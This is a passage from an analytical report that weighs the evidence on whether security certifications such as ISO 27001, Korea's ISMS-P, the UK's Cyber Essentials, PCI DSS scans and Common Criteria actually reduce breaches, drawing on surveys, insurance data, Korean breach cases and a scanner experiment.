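Managers who adopt the standard generally think it makes their organisations safer. In Mirtsch's survey of German organisations, they rated the reduction in breach risk at about 4 out of 5. The 24 respondents who followed the standard without a certificate gave a slightly higher rating (4.1) than the 15 who had one (3.8), but the difference was not statistically significant. Certified organisations reported significantly larger gains in reputation and sales. With so few respondents, these results are only suggestive, but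 they fit the idea that any security benefit comes from following the standard and that the certificate mainly helps a firm to sell.

### Studies that count breaches

Mirtsch's survey of 180 organisations is also one of the few studies that cover incidents. It included a question on whether an incident had ever affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information. Of these organisations, 53 had adopted ISO 27001, and 20 of those were certified.

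| Answer | ISO 27001 adopters (53) | Other organisations (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 (30%) | 28 (22%) |
| No | 18 (34%) | 72 (57%) |
| Don't know | 8 (15%) | 19 (15%) |
| No answer | 11 (21%) | 8 (6%) |

Among organisations that answered yes or no, 47% of adopters had suffered an incident, compared with 28% of the others, although Mirtsch writes that adopters had fewer breaches. The published table compares adopters with the whole sample, so the figures in the right-hand column come from subtracting adopters from that sample. Özmen and colleagues repeat Mirtsch's mistake and apply it to certified organisations, for which the survey gives no separate figures.

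The survey doesn't show that ISO 27001 causes breaches either. Counting every adopter that declined to answer as having had no incident shrinks the gap to 8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The adopters also tended to be larger (45% had more than 1,000 staff, compared with 35% of the others), and they included all eight IT and communications firms in the sample. Firms like these attract more attacks and probably notice more of them. Some incidents may also have happened before the firm adopted the standard, although few adopters said a specific event had prompted them to adopt it.

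Horikawa (2017), in a doctoral thesis at Shizuoka University, reports that incidents do not fall at some certified Japanese organisations. Horikawa argues that an organisation writing its first risk assessment can't foresee the incidents that will occur in daily work. The thesis sensibly proposes logging every incident and using the log to choose controls for the next cycle. This suggests that studies should follow firms for several years after certification, because certification may be least useful in the first year.

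*보안 7대 위협을 이용한 ISMS-P 인증효과에 관한 연구* measured the "effect" of ISMS-P certification by asking 50 IT workers how well it could protect their company against seven threats. Their answers record what they expected from certification rather than what happened after it.

No published study appears to have compared breaches at matched certified and uncertified firms before and after ISO 27001 certification. Such a study would be feasible because certificates and breach notifications are both dated, but it would be hard to determine which breaches fell within each certificate's scope.

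### Why no certified company was among the victims

PECB, which sells ISO 27001 training and certification, says that none of the companies in a survey of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 held a certificate at the time, and it presents this as a reason to get one.

The claim means little without knowing how many certified companies to expect on such a list. According to PECB's own figures, about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified at the end of 2014, a tiny share of all businesses. Suppose the list has 20 companies and certificates do nothing. If 2% of comparable companies were certified, there would be a 67% chance that none of the 20 was. If 10% were certified, the chance would be 12%. Finding no certified companies would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 14% of comparable companies were certified.

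That seems unlikely, because many of the best-known breaches of those years, such as Home Depot's, happened at American companies, and the United States is not among the six countries with the most certificates that Podrecca studied (Japan, China, the UK, India, Germany and Italy).

PECB also says that some of the breached companies had implemented the standard without a certificate. This weakens its argument, because following ISO 27001 on paper did not prevent those breaches. PECB responds that nobody can know how well the companies followed it. But if every breach counts as proof that a firm didn't implement the standard properly, no breach could ever be evidence against the standard.

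### South Korea's state-run scheme

South Korea provides more data because the government runs its scheme and the National Assembly asks for figures. The scheme has two certificates: ISMS, which dates from 2001 and covers security, and ISMS-P, which was created in 2018 and adds privacy. Internet providers, data centres and online services with more than 10 billion won (about $6.5 million) in yearly revenue or a million daily users must hold at least ISMS. Both certificates last three years, with yearly follow-up audits, and 1,281 were in force in October 2026.

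By December 2025, 27 of 263 ISMS-P holders, or about 10%, had suffered data breaches. That share is lower than the 43% of British businesses that identified a breach or attack in a single year and higher than the yearly 1.2% in Liu's American data. Neither comparison is fair, because the British figure includes minor phishing attempts and the American one counts only publicly reported breaches.

The right benchmark would be uncertified Korean companies of the same size and industry that held similar amounts of personal data over the same years. If 20% of them had suffered breaches, the certified companies' rate would be half as high, but if only 5% had, it would be twice as high. Such a group is hard to find because most large Korean companies that handle a lot of data have certificates.

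The 10% also covers an unclear period. A company certified last month has had almost no time to suffer a breach while certified, but one certified in 2019 has had years. If the 263 companies had held certificates for three years on average, and all the breaches happened in that time, the yearly rate would be about 3.4%.

A newer count covers both certificates. As 방 reported in *이연희 의원 "ISMS 인증 무용...대기업 과징금 경감 수단 전락"* (2026), a lawmaker obtained data showing that certified companies had reported 531 security incidents between 2021 and June 2026:

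| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 25 | 101 | 96 | 178 | 110 |

Attacks also rose elsewhere, so the eightfold rise in four years does not by itself show that the scheme failed. In the first half of 2025, incidents rose more than 50% from a year earlier at private companies in general and more than 75% at certified companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"*. This crude difference-in-differences counts against certification, but it is weak evidence because telecoms and online platforms, which must be certified, may have become more attractive targets that year.

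The lawmaker who released the 2025 figures blamed the previous government for introducing a simplified certificate with few on-site inspections. That certificate can't explain the whole rise, because reported incidents had already quadrupled from 25 to 101 in 2023, before it existed.

These counts include only reported incidents, and some companies hid theirs. The telecoms company KT discovered malware on its servers in March 2024 and did not report it, according to the privacy regulator's account of its investigation (PIPC, 2026). The 96 incidents on record for 2024 therefore leave out at least one serious case. KT also deleted logs from ten servers in April 2025, while investigators were checking the country's telecoms companies for malware.

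Researchers could do a better study before the wider ISMS-P obligation takes effect by comparing incidents at companies just above and just below the revenue threshold for ISMS. KISA holds the certificates and receives the incident reports. But the lawmaker Lee Yeon-hee asked it for a list of certified companies that had been hacked, and it had not supplied one by the parliamentary hearing in October 2026.

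### Breaches inside and outside the scope

Three large Korean breaches show how much the meaning of a certificate depends on its scope.

| Company | What its ISMS-P certificate covered | Where the breach happened |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Customer services such as T World and T Membership | Mobile network servers |
| KT | Some IT services | Mobile network |
| Coupang | All Coupang services | Login system |

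SK Telecom's ISMS-P certificate did not cover the servers from which attackers took SIM-card data on about 23 million subscribers, in a breach that became public in 2025. The privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won, a record until Coupang's fine, and refused to reduce the fine on account of the certificate because its scope was narrow.

Criminals broke into KT's network through femtocells, small base stations that the company installs in homes and businesses to improve reception. They copied the login credentials of lost femtocells onto their own devices, which let them join the network and intercept calls and text messages, including payment codes. They had access for almost a year. KT had made the credentials valid for ten years and accepted connections from foreign internet addresses. The regulator found that data on 16,647 subscribers had leaked and that 368 of them had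 lost about 240 million won (roughly $160,000) to fraudulent payments. It recommended that KT extend its ISMS-P certificate to the network.

A breach at a certified company is therefore not always a failure of the audit. An examiner who looked only at T Membership could not have found a fault in SK Telecom's network. A study of whether audits work should leave out breaches outside the audited scope, but a study of whether certified companies are safer should include them. The public figure of 27 breached companies does not separate breaches inside that scope from those outside it.

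A company may certify a narrow scope in good faith as a first step. Samsung Electronics Service, which repairs Samsung products, certified six systems in 2021, including its website and chatbot, and added others in 2024. It got its first ISMS-P certificate in 2026, according to iNews24's *삼성전자서비스, 전자제품 서비스 업계 첫 ISMS-P 인증* (2026). But customers who see a certification logo on a website rarely know which systems it covers, and the company has little reason to tell them.

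Coupang is a harder case for the scheme's defenders, because they can't blame a narrow scope.

In the column *침해사고와 보안 인증* (2026), Kang Eun-sung, a professor of security at Seoul Women's University, argues that such cases don't discredit ISMS-P. Management system standards are written on the assumption that incidents will happen, so they include requirements for responding to them. Attackers can study a target for years and use methods that did not exist at the time of the audit. Kang adds that some of the breached companies also held ISO 27001 certificates and that hardly anyone criticised ISO 27001, perhaps because the Korean government doesn't run it.

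Kang is right that a single breach proves very little, but the scheme still needs some measure of success. At the October hearing, the head of KISA agreed that the purpose of certification was to reduce security incidents. If so, the number of incidents should matter, and the government should collect the figures needed for a fair comparison, because without them nobody could tell whether the scheme prevents a third of breaches or none.

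### The 2026 reform

In April 2026, the science ministry and the privacy regulator announced a reform of both certificates, after parliament had changed the relevant laws in March. The regulator's chair, Song Kyung-hee, had criticised the existing audit as a "snapshot" that assessed a company at one point in time, according to Asia Business Daily. The reform changes most steps of the process:

- **Scope.** Companies will have to include their internet-facing systems, and later all equipment connected with the certified service.
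- **Entry.** A preliminary review will check basic points, including passwords, encryption, software updates and whether the company has a list of its systems. A company that fails must fix the problems before the main audit.
- **Testing.** Examiners will watch live demonstrations, look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, in which experts try to break in.
- **Follow-up.** After a serious incident, the audit stops until the government has investigated, and a larger team then checks the company again. The authorities will also have specific grounds for revoking certificates.

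Shin & Kim describe three tiers of certification, with the strictest for companies such as telecoms carriers and data centres. Examiners will also receive technical guidelines, which auditors and certification bodies requested in March because they worried that different examiners would reach different results.

The wider scope could have made the most difference at SK Telecom and KT, where examiners might at least have looked at the right network. A penetration tester could plausibly have discovered that KT accepted femtocells from foreign addresses. For Coupang, the preliminary review would probably not have helped, because its basic checks don't obviously cover who has a copy of a signing key. A live demonstration might have helped if the examiner had thought to ask staff to show how they replaced keys after the most recent departure of an engineer. The examiner would then have seen that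 the procedure was inadequate.

Only part of the reform is in place. According to Digital Today, the changes to monitoring and revocation were due to start in the second half of 2026, and the tiers and the wider obligation to hold ISMS-P in 2027. A science ministry official told the October hearing that a stricter audit had already begun this year. It takes at least two weeks and includes site visits, whereas the usual audit was a one-week document review. KISA also plans to use AI in audits, which should make reviewing written evidence more efficient as site and technical checks grow, according to *ISMS-P 심사에 AI 활용 추진…실효성·효율 동시 강화* (박, 2026).

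By that hearing, ten months after KISA began reviewing Coupang's certificate, nobody had revoked a certificate because of a breach. Coupang's expires in March 2027, so the company may face a recertification audit before anyone decides whether to revoke it.

The government's emergency response to the 2025 breaches shows how easily testing can revert to paperwork. In October 2025 it promised to check 1,650 important IT systems for vulnerabilities, 949 of them at ISMS-certified companies. According to 방's *과기정통부 "ISMS 인증 사후심사 통해 지속 현장 검증"* (2026), the ministry asked private companies to check themselves and submit confirmations signed by their chief executives. Some companies that had reported completing the checks suffered leaks in 2026. The ministry replied that it required the signatures so that staff would not treat the checks as a formality, and that it was verifying the results on site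 during this year's follow-up audits.

On those visits, examiners are comparing what several hundred companies said about their own systems with what they find, much as Pentagon assessors did with contractors' scores. If the ministry published how often the two disagreed, and later how many companies with and without discrepancies suffered a breach, that would be a first test of whether on-site checks identify the certified companies most at risk.

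## Certificates tied to a short list of technical controls

ISO 27001 lets each organisation decide how strict its controls should be, whereas the British scheme Cyber Essentials sets the same five technical controls for everyone. That should make the effect of Cyber Essentials easier to measure. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

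### Five controls and two levels

Before Cyber Essentials launched in 2014, CESG, a forerunner of the NCSC, investigated attacks on several large organisations. In the NCSC blog post *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W recalls that the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and that at least one of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. The list was therefore based on real harm, but officials chose the controls after studying these attacks, so the controls were bound to fit them.

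| Control | What it requires | Example of what it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | The internet can reach only the services that need to be reachable | An intruder connecting to a forgotten database |
| Secure configuration | Computers run only what they need, with safe settings | A login with a factory-set password |
| User access control | Only authorised people have accounts, with no more access than their job needs | A stolen junior account that can change the whole network |
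| Malware protection | Devices block known malware and untrusted software | An infected attachment running on a laptop |
| Security update management | Software has no known flaw for which a fix is available | An attack through a flaw the vendor fixed months ago |

At the basic level, which the government calls a verified self-assessment, an assessor only marks a questionnaire. At the Plus level, technical tests cover a sample of systems. Both certificates last a year. The applicant can still narrow the scope. In an older question booklet on the website of the accountants' institute ICAEW, applicants can choose the whole organisation or a sub-unit, such as the British arm of a multinational.

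### Where the 92% comes from

According to Anne W, the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance that certified organisations can get. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, published the figure in September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*.

According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the free policy pays out up to £25,000 and is open only to UK-based organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and certify the whole organisation. The certified organisations in the comparison are therefore probably small or medium-sized, and the result may not apply to large ones.

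The uncertified comparison group is harder to identify. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's science and technology department commissioned, describes an earlier version of the figure as a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. Since the free policy goes only to certified organisations, the uncertified organisations presumably bought theirs. The NCSC, IASME and DSIT publications that report the figures don't identify these organisations or give the number of policyholders or claims. They also mention no adjustment for size, industry or earlier security.

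Several differences between the groups could produce fewer claims without any effect from the certificate:

- An organisation that buys cyber insurance may do so because it has already suffered an attack or expects one.
- An organisation that pays for a policy is likely to remember it after an attack. One that got it free with a certificate may forget, or claim on a larger policy from another insurer. Some certified organisations told DSIT's evaluators that they already had higher cover elsewhere.
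- The uncertified group may include larger companies, which claim more often. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim.

Other biases could make the scheme look less effective than it is. For example, certified organisations may notice more attacks. The official comparison leaves these questions open, so it can't prove that the scheme works. The government may not have been able to check the comparison. In a parliamentary answer from 2022 or earlier, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said it did not hold figures on payouts because the insurance was a commercial arrangement between IASME and certificate holders.

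The figure has also changed a lot:

| Year published | Reduction in claims | What officials said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | Applies to small and medium-sized certified firms (NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022)) |
| 2023 | 80% | Uses 2022 claims and compares holders of the same policy |
| 2024 | 92% | Comes from the provider of the free insurance |

The 80% was the figure for an earlier year. The rise from 60% to 92% in two years is harder to explain. It means that certified organisations went from 40% of the other group's claim rate to 8%, and the scheme can hardly have become five times as effective with the same basic controls.

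Chance could explain the rise if claims are very rare. In DSIT's survey, 55% of users said they had taken the free insurance, which would be about 17,000 of the 31,294 organisations with certificates in early 2024. The insurer At-Bay has reported a claims frequency of 0.12% across its customers. At that rate, 17,000 uncertified organisations would make about 20 claims, and the three published percentages would mean roughly eight, four and two claims from certified organisations. If the normal rate is nearer 1%, they would mean about 68, 34 and 14, and chance could not explain the difference. In that case, the insurer most likely changed its method or a different mix of organisations bought the policy.

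Officials have nevertheless used the figure more and more broadly. The scheme's page, *Cyber Essentials*, shows "92%" above the words "More resilient", though a claims rate does not measure resilience. *Cyber Essentials scheme* puts it beside a statement that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". According to Computer Weekly, DSIT was still citing it in 2026 as the reduction in claims "last year". This is probably the 2024 figure again, since a later year is unlikely to have produced exactly the same percentage.

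The wealth manager St James's Place required more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the certificate was mandatory, the fall can't be due to careful businesses volunteering. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group, and the public summaries do not define an incident. A company that imposes a certificate on its whole network is also likely to tighten other security measures at the same time.

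### What certified organisations told the government

The consultancy Pye Tait carried out the evaluation for DSIT. In late 2023 it surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. It also interviewed 33 of the users.

The evaluators chose not to count successful attacks, because an organisation may never have had one or may not want to admit it, so most of the results are opinions. 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident that they could keep reducing their risks. But organisations that had never certified were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators plausibly attribute this to overconfidence, but users may be overconfident too.

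Users rated from 1 to 10 how far they would have put each control in place if they had never certified. The average was 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three, and the most common answer for every control was 10. Taken at face value, these answers imply that the certificate changed very little, and that certified organisations have fewer claims mainly because they were already careful.

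The answers probably exaggerate this, since people easily believe they would have done the sensible thing anyway. One large company told the interviewers that it had found 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life only because of Cyber Essentials, and that nobody would otherwise have tracked them. The selection effect may also be weaker for organisations that had little choice about certifying. The most common main reason for first certifying, given by 35% of users, was that government contracts required it.

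The evaluators gave the two groups a similar mix of sizes and nations but did not match them on anything else, and some differences remained. Among organisations with fewer than ten staff, 14% of the Cyber Essentials users also used ISO 27001, compared with 4% of those that had never certified. Only 0.2% of British businesses of this size had a Cyber Essentials certificate, so those that did were unusual. Low uptake also limits what the scheme can do for the country as a whole. Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that low uptake makes the scheme's value for money hard to judge.

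The survey did find a gap that Cyber Essentials might fill. Of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but it shows that an organisation can have a certified system for managing risk and still lack basic safeguards.

Counting attacks would have created other problems. An earlier survey by the research firm Britain Thinks found that 50% of Cyber Essentials users had noticed being targeted in the previous year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never certified. One large organisation told Pye Tait that it now records more incidents but that fewer get through. Comparing all recorded incidents would make the scheme look harmful, though comparing only successful attacks might show a benefit.

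The government's longitudinal survey, which returns to the same organisations over several years, may already provide better data. Computer Weekly reports that the share of businesses in the survey saying they follow Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% in the latest year. Researchers could use the survey for a difference-in-differences study of successful attacks at the businesses that had just adopted the controls.

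### The claim that the controls stop 99% of vulnerabilities

DSIT also relies on a government-funded technical study, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). The researchers interviewed four firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, and modelled each one's network. They then took a random sample of 200 vulnerabilities from a public list of about 10,500 published in 2013 and 2014, and worked out which ones affected each firm. Two researchers independently judged on paper whether the five controls would deal with those vulnerabilities. The researchers did not attack or scan any networks.

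The 2019 journal version of *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports results for the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of them (69%), partly dealt with 40 (29%) and failed against two, so they gave at least partial protection against 98.5%. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm stayed exposed until the vendor released a fix.

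The 2015 report rounds the combined result for the four firms to "more than 99%". DSIT applies that figure to all 200 vulnerabilities, but the correct figure for those is 96%, or 66% if partial protection is excluded.

The comparison also overstates the scheme's effect. The researchers found that none of the vulnerabilities would be mitigated without the controls, but few real firms have no firewall, no antivirus software and no updates. Users in DSIT's survey thought they would have had most of the controls anyway, so a certificate's effect must be much smaller than the difference between 0% and 99%.

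*Basic Cyber Hygiene* also acknowledges assuming that firms install every fix promptly and correctly, and that they follow the guidelines almost perfectly. In practice, firms often patch late. The paper leaves open how closely certified firms follow the guidelines and recommends research on this.

Woods and Seymour add that attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. They exploit only about 5% of them, which would be about seven of the 137. If those seven included the two that the controls can't stop, the controls would cover at most 71% of the vulnerabilities attackers use. But criminals also favor old flaws with well-known fixes, and prompt patching would stop those. The random sample could therefore make the controls look better or worse than they are.

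More importantly, the study covers remote attacks that use widely available tools, but excludes targeted attacks, insider attacks and phishing, which is the most common attack on British businesses.

### Which safeguards go with fewer incidents

Field studies, which are fairly new, avoid the artificial setting by following organisations that real attackers target. In *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues (2016) found little scientific evidence of any clear way to measure how well controls work. Woods and Seymour's 2024 review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, drew on 18 field studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia.

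The studies counted different things, from infected computers to insurance claims, so Woods and Seymour could not average their results. They collected 128 results linking a safeguard to an outcome, grouped similar safeguards and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top of individual studies. On this basis, they ranked reducing exposure to attack first and fast patching second.

The insurance broker Marsh provides some of the clearest numbers. It compared the questionnaire answers of organisations with their later claims. These are six of the eleven safeguards it tested:

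| Safeguard | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off services nobody needs | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Second login factor | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each safeguard without adjusting for the others. A firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so 5.58 is likely too high. Even so, it is less than half the effect the British government quotes, a 92% reduction, which would make a certified organisation 12.5 times less likely to claim. Five controls together could do more than one, but only if the uncertified organisations had very few of them.

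Gallagher Re found that patching speed was the most useful technical predictor of claims. The insurer Coalition reported that customers with a single unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely.

Many of these companies sell insurance or security ratings, but Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top-ranked safeguards are mostly careful routine work, which is hard to sell. A ranking shaped by commercial interest would more likely put a particular product at the top.

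The ranking supports the design of Cyber Essentials, because its five controls cover the two measures with the strongest evidence. Firewalls and secure configuration both reduce exposure, and security update management is patching. Patching also contributed to stopping more vulnerabilities than any other control in the study by Such and colleagues.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The result for the second login factor is the most puzzling in the review. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to an individual account by 99%, and Google found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. In Marsh's data, however, the second factor was the least effective of the eleven safeguards.

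Woods and Seymour suggest that much of the benefit of a second login factor disappears when an organisation rolls it out inconsistently. Suppose that a firm has 100 accounts, each with a 0.5% chance of being hacked in a year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is 39%. If a second factor cuts the risk to every account by 99%, this falls to 0.5%. But if ten old accounts never get it, the chance is 5.3%, more than ten times as high. A firm with full coverage and a firm with this gap would both tell an insurer that they use a second factor. An attacker who looked for the ten unprotected accounts would have an even higher chance of getting in.

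Another possible explanation is that Marsh's clients are large companies that attract more skilled attackers. Firms' answers may also partly reflect how well run they are. In another study in the review, organisations with a second login factor were less likely to pay a ransom (69% paid, against 81% of the others), although a login check does not help restore locked files. If good management explains part of the results, even Marsh's modest figure may overstate the benefit.

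Woods and Seymour's emphasis on how well an organisation implements a control suggests different questions for an assessor:

| Yes-or-no question | More informative question |
|---|---|
| Do you install security updates? | How many days did the slowest machine take to get the last critical one? |
| Do you have a firewall? | Which services can a stranger reach from the internet, and who needs each one? |
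| Do you use a second login factor? | Which accounts still lack one? |
| Do staff connect remotely through a secure gateway? | Which product is it, and is it up to date? |

The last question matters because Coalition found that organisations with exposed Fortinet gateway devices were three times as likely to make a claim. Such results can't show whether the product or the firms that bought it were responsible.

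Woods and Seymour go further and argue that compulsory controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather have governments help firms, for example by paying for public lists of the vulnerabilities that attackers are using. The lists are a good idea, but the evidence against compulsory controls is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Marsh's figure for hardening, the largest in its study, itself came from a questionnaire. A firm that says it does not install updates does not install them quickly, so a checklist can still identify the firms that do nothing. It is much worse at separating firms that do the job adequately from those that do it well. That fits Kwon and Johnson's finding that compliance helped only the hospitals with immature security.

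Cyber Essentials is stricter than a plain checklist. For example, firms must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days, so customers learn something about how quickly a firm acts if it answers honestly. Cafcass, a public body that advises the family courts, told the evaluators that it now meets this deadline. But at the basic level, the assessor normally has only the applicant's word that it does. One organisation that checks its own suppliers told the evaluators that it gave the basic certificate little weight for this reason.

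The Plus level partly addresses the problem by testing real devices. In a master's dissertation, *Mind the security gap*, Cooper (2023) argues that this still does not give a customer independent assurance. Cooper surveyed large organisations, examined each question and test, interviewed a former assessor and worked out an example of how a firm could pass both levels without implementing the controls. The dissertation does not show that firms actually cheat this way.

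Cooper's main case is the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, which held a Plus certificate when it suffered a major attack in December 2020 and was still recovering two years later. The attack probably began with a phishing email, which the five controls make less dangerous but can't prevent. The agency had about 1,300 staff, and an assessor who tests a sample of devices at an organisation that size can easily miss the one that lets an attacker in.

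## Certificates based on testing: payment-card scans and Common Criteria

Payment-card scans and Common Criteria evaluations rely much more on technical tests than Cyber Essentials Plus does. Testing can expose a false claim that a document review would miss, but it helps only if the tests find the faults that matter and the system stays the same afterwards.

### Who has to prove what to the card companies

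Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council that writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve requirements range from firewalls to a written security policy, and they apply to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Merchants show their compliance to the bank that handles their card payments. What they have to show depends on their size, as in these levels from Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*:

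| Level | Mastercard payments a year | Yearly proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | A full assessment, signed by an approved assessor, a certified employee or a company officer |
| 2 | Over 1 million, up to 6 million | A questionnaire; for some versions, an approved assessor or certified employee must take part |
| 3 | Over 20,000, up to 1 million, online | A questionnaire |
| 4 | All other merchants | A questionnaire |

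Mastercard doesn't require merchants at Levels 3 and 4 to prove their compliance to it, and only expects their banks to manage the risk. Visa's *Data security compliance* also calls for a quarterly scan by a council-approved company, though for one group of merchants only "if applicable". Discover doesn't require even its largest merchants to submit scan results unless it asks for them, according to Discover Global Network's *Validation reporting requirements*.

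For most shops, the scan is the only part of the proof that doesn't come from the shop itself, and it covers very little. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) found in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* that a scanner could automatically check 31 of the 340 questions in the longest questionnaire for merchants. Most of the rest concern company policies and what the shop's software can do, which nobody can see from outside.

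### A test shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues then tested the scanners on an online shop they built with real shopping software and 35 planted flaws. For example, its database was open to the internet, and an attacker could type database commands into its login forms (SQL injection). Scanners could detect 29 of the flaws from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as keeping the security codes from customers' cards. Of the 29 detectable flaws, 26 were serious enough that a shop must fix them to pass.

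The researchers ordered scans from six companies as ordinary customers. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company told them to fix, then had it scan the shop again to get the shop certified as compliant. The remaining flaws show how insecure a shop can be and still pass.

| Scanner | Price a year | Council-approved? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop | Must-fix flaws found but passed |
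|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 (same engine) | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 | 2 |

Rahaman and colleagues write in their abstract that none of the six scanners fully followed the council's scanning rules, but elsewhere they write that five of the six did not. Their table shows that the two counts differ because of Scanner 2. It refused to pass the shop until every flaw it had found was fixed, so it applied the pass mark correctly, but it still certified the shop with seven serious flaws that it had missed. The other five also certified the shop with flaws that they had found themselves.

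Passing a shop with a known flaw is the more troubling failure, because better technology wouldn't prevent it. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have failed the shop automatically, yet four certified it anyway. A scanning company that fails fewer shops may keep more customers.

The scanners missed flaws partly for technical reasons. None of the six found the SQL injection flaws, although each sent the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general website scanners on the flaws that the card scanners had missed. One of these found one of the two SQL injection flaws, and the other three found neither.

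The experiment is small, with only five independent results because two scanners share an engine, and it can't show whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones. It shows that a shop with serious flaws could pass at every company tested, and that paying six times as much for the same engine made no difference. Unlike the studies of SOC 2 and ISO 27001, it also measures how many known faults an assessor finds.

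### What the researchers found in real shops

Rahaman and colleagues next examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Aggressive testing could have disrupted them, so the researchers wrote a gentler scanner that ran only 17 of the 29 tests. Even so, 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have made them fail.

This figure depends heavily on one flaw. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. An altered script can copy card details as customers type them, but an attacker has to alter it first. The researchers rated flaws as high severity if any attacker could exploit them immediately. Their counts for these flaws add up to 334, so at most 28% of the sites had one. The most common, on 14% of sites, was failing to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection.

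The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because their banks should have required one. If some never had, their banks failed to check, and the 86% partly measures weak enforcement.

The council has since changed the standard. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022, according to PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published*, and its new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025, according to RSI Security's *PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Some of them address flaws in the study:

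- Merchants must list the scripts on their payment pages, give a reason for each one and set up alerts for changes, as Young (2024), in *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements*, explains.
- Scanners that merchants run inside their own networks must log in to the systems they examine, according to Young, which lets them see more than an outsider can.
- Merchants must confirm that the certificates that protect card numbers in transit are valid and haven't expired, according to Young. An expired certificate was one of the flaws in the test shop.

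Version 4.0.1 followed in 2024. According to SecurityMetrics' *Updates to PCI DSS v4.0.1*, it added no requirements and narrowed a 30-day deadline for installing fixes so that it covers only critical vulnerabilities.

These changes mainly affect merchants. The outside scanning companies follow a separate guide and are approved by passing a test on a practice system. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it had sent their paper to the companies that run this test, and that it keeps changing the test so that scanners can't learn the answers. Repeating the experiment with a new test shop would show whether the scanners have improved.

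### Compliance and card theft

Rahaman and colleagues didn't measure whether shops that pass a scan lose less card data. They point out that the American retailer Target had been marked as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013, but that is a single case.

Visa doesn't treat an earlier pass as conclusive proof of compliance. It can charge a merchant's bank for non-compliance, and may waive the charge if a forensic investigation after a breach finds no sign that the merchant was breaking the standard. This gives merchants a reason to comply in practice and not only on paper.

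But these investigations would be poor evidence that the standard prevents breaches. Suppose investigators found a violation at 86% of breached shops. If 86% of all shops have a violation, investigators would find the same rate even if violations had nothing to do with breaches.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A Common Criteria evaluation is much more thorough than a scan. The laboratory checks the vendor's claims and also looks for vulnerabilities, which can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

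The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the laboratory examines more detailed evidence, but the product doesn't necessarily have more safeguards. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the vendor can describe the design informally at EAL2 but must provide a formal specification at EAL7. Even at EAL7, the vendor doesn't have to prove mathematically that the finished code matches the specification.

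The United States has dropped Common Criteria's assurance levels. A product there must exactly match a published profile for its category, which makes products easier to compare, but buyers can't ask for a deeper evaluation. An expert whom Ferreira and colleagues interviewed recalled a decision to stop relying on source code reviews because they were expensive and laboratories did them inconsistently.

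The certificate applies to one version of the product in one setup, called the evaluated configuration, and the vendor has to supply instructions for setting it up that way. The vendor can also assume that something outside the scope provides part of the security. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers couldn't connect anything to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, the part many buyers would worry about most.

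### Vulnerabilities in certified products

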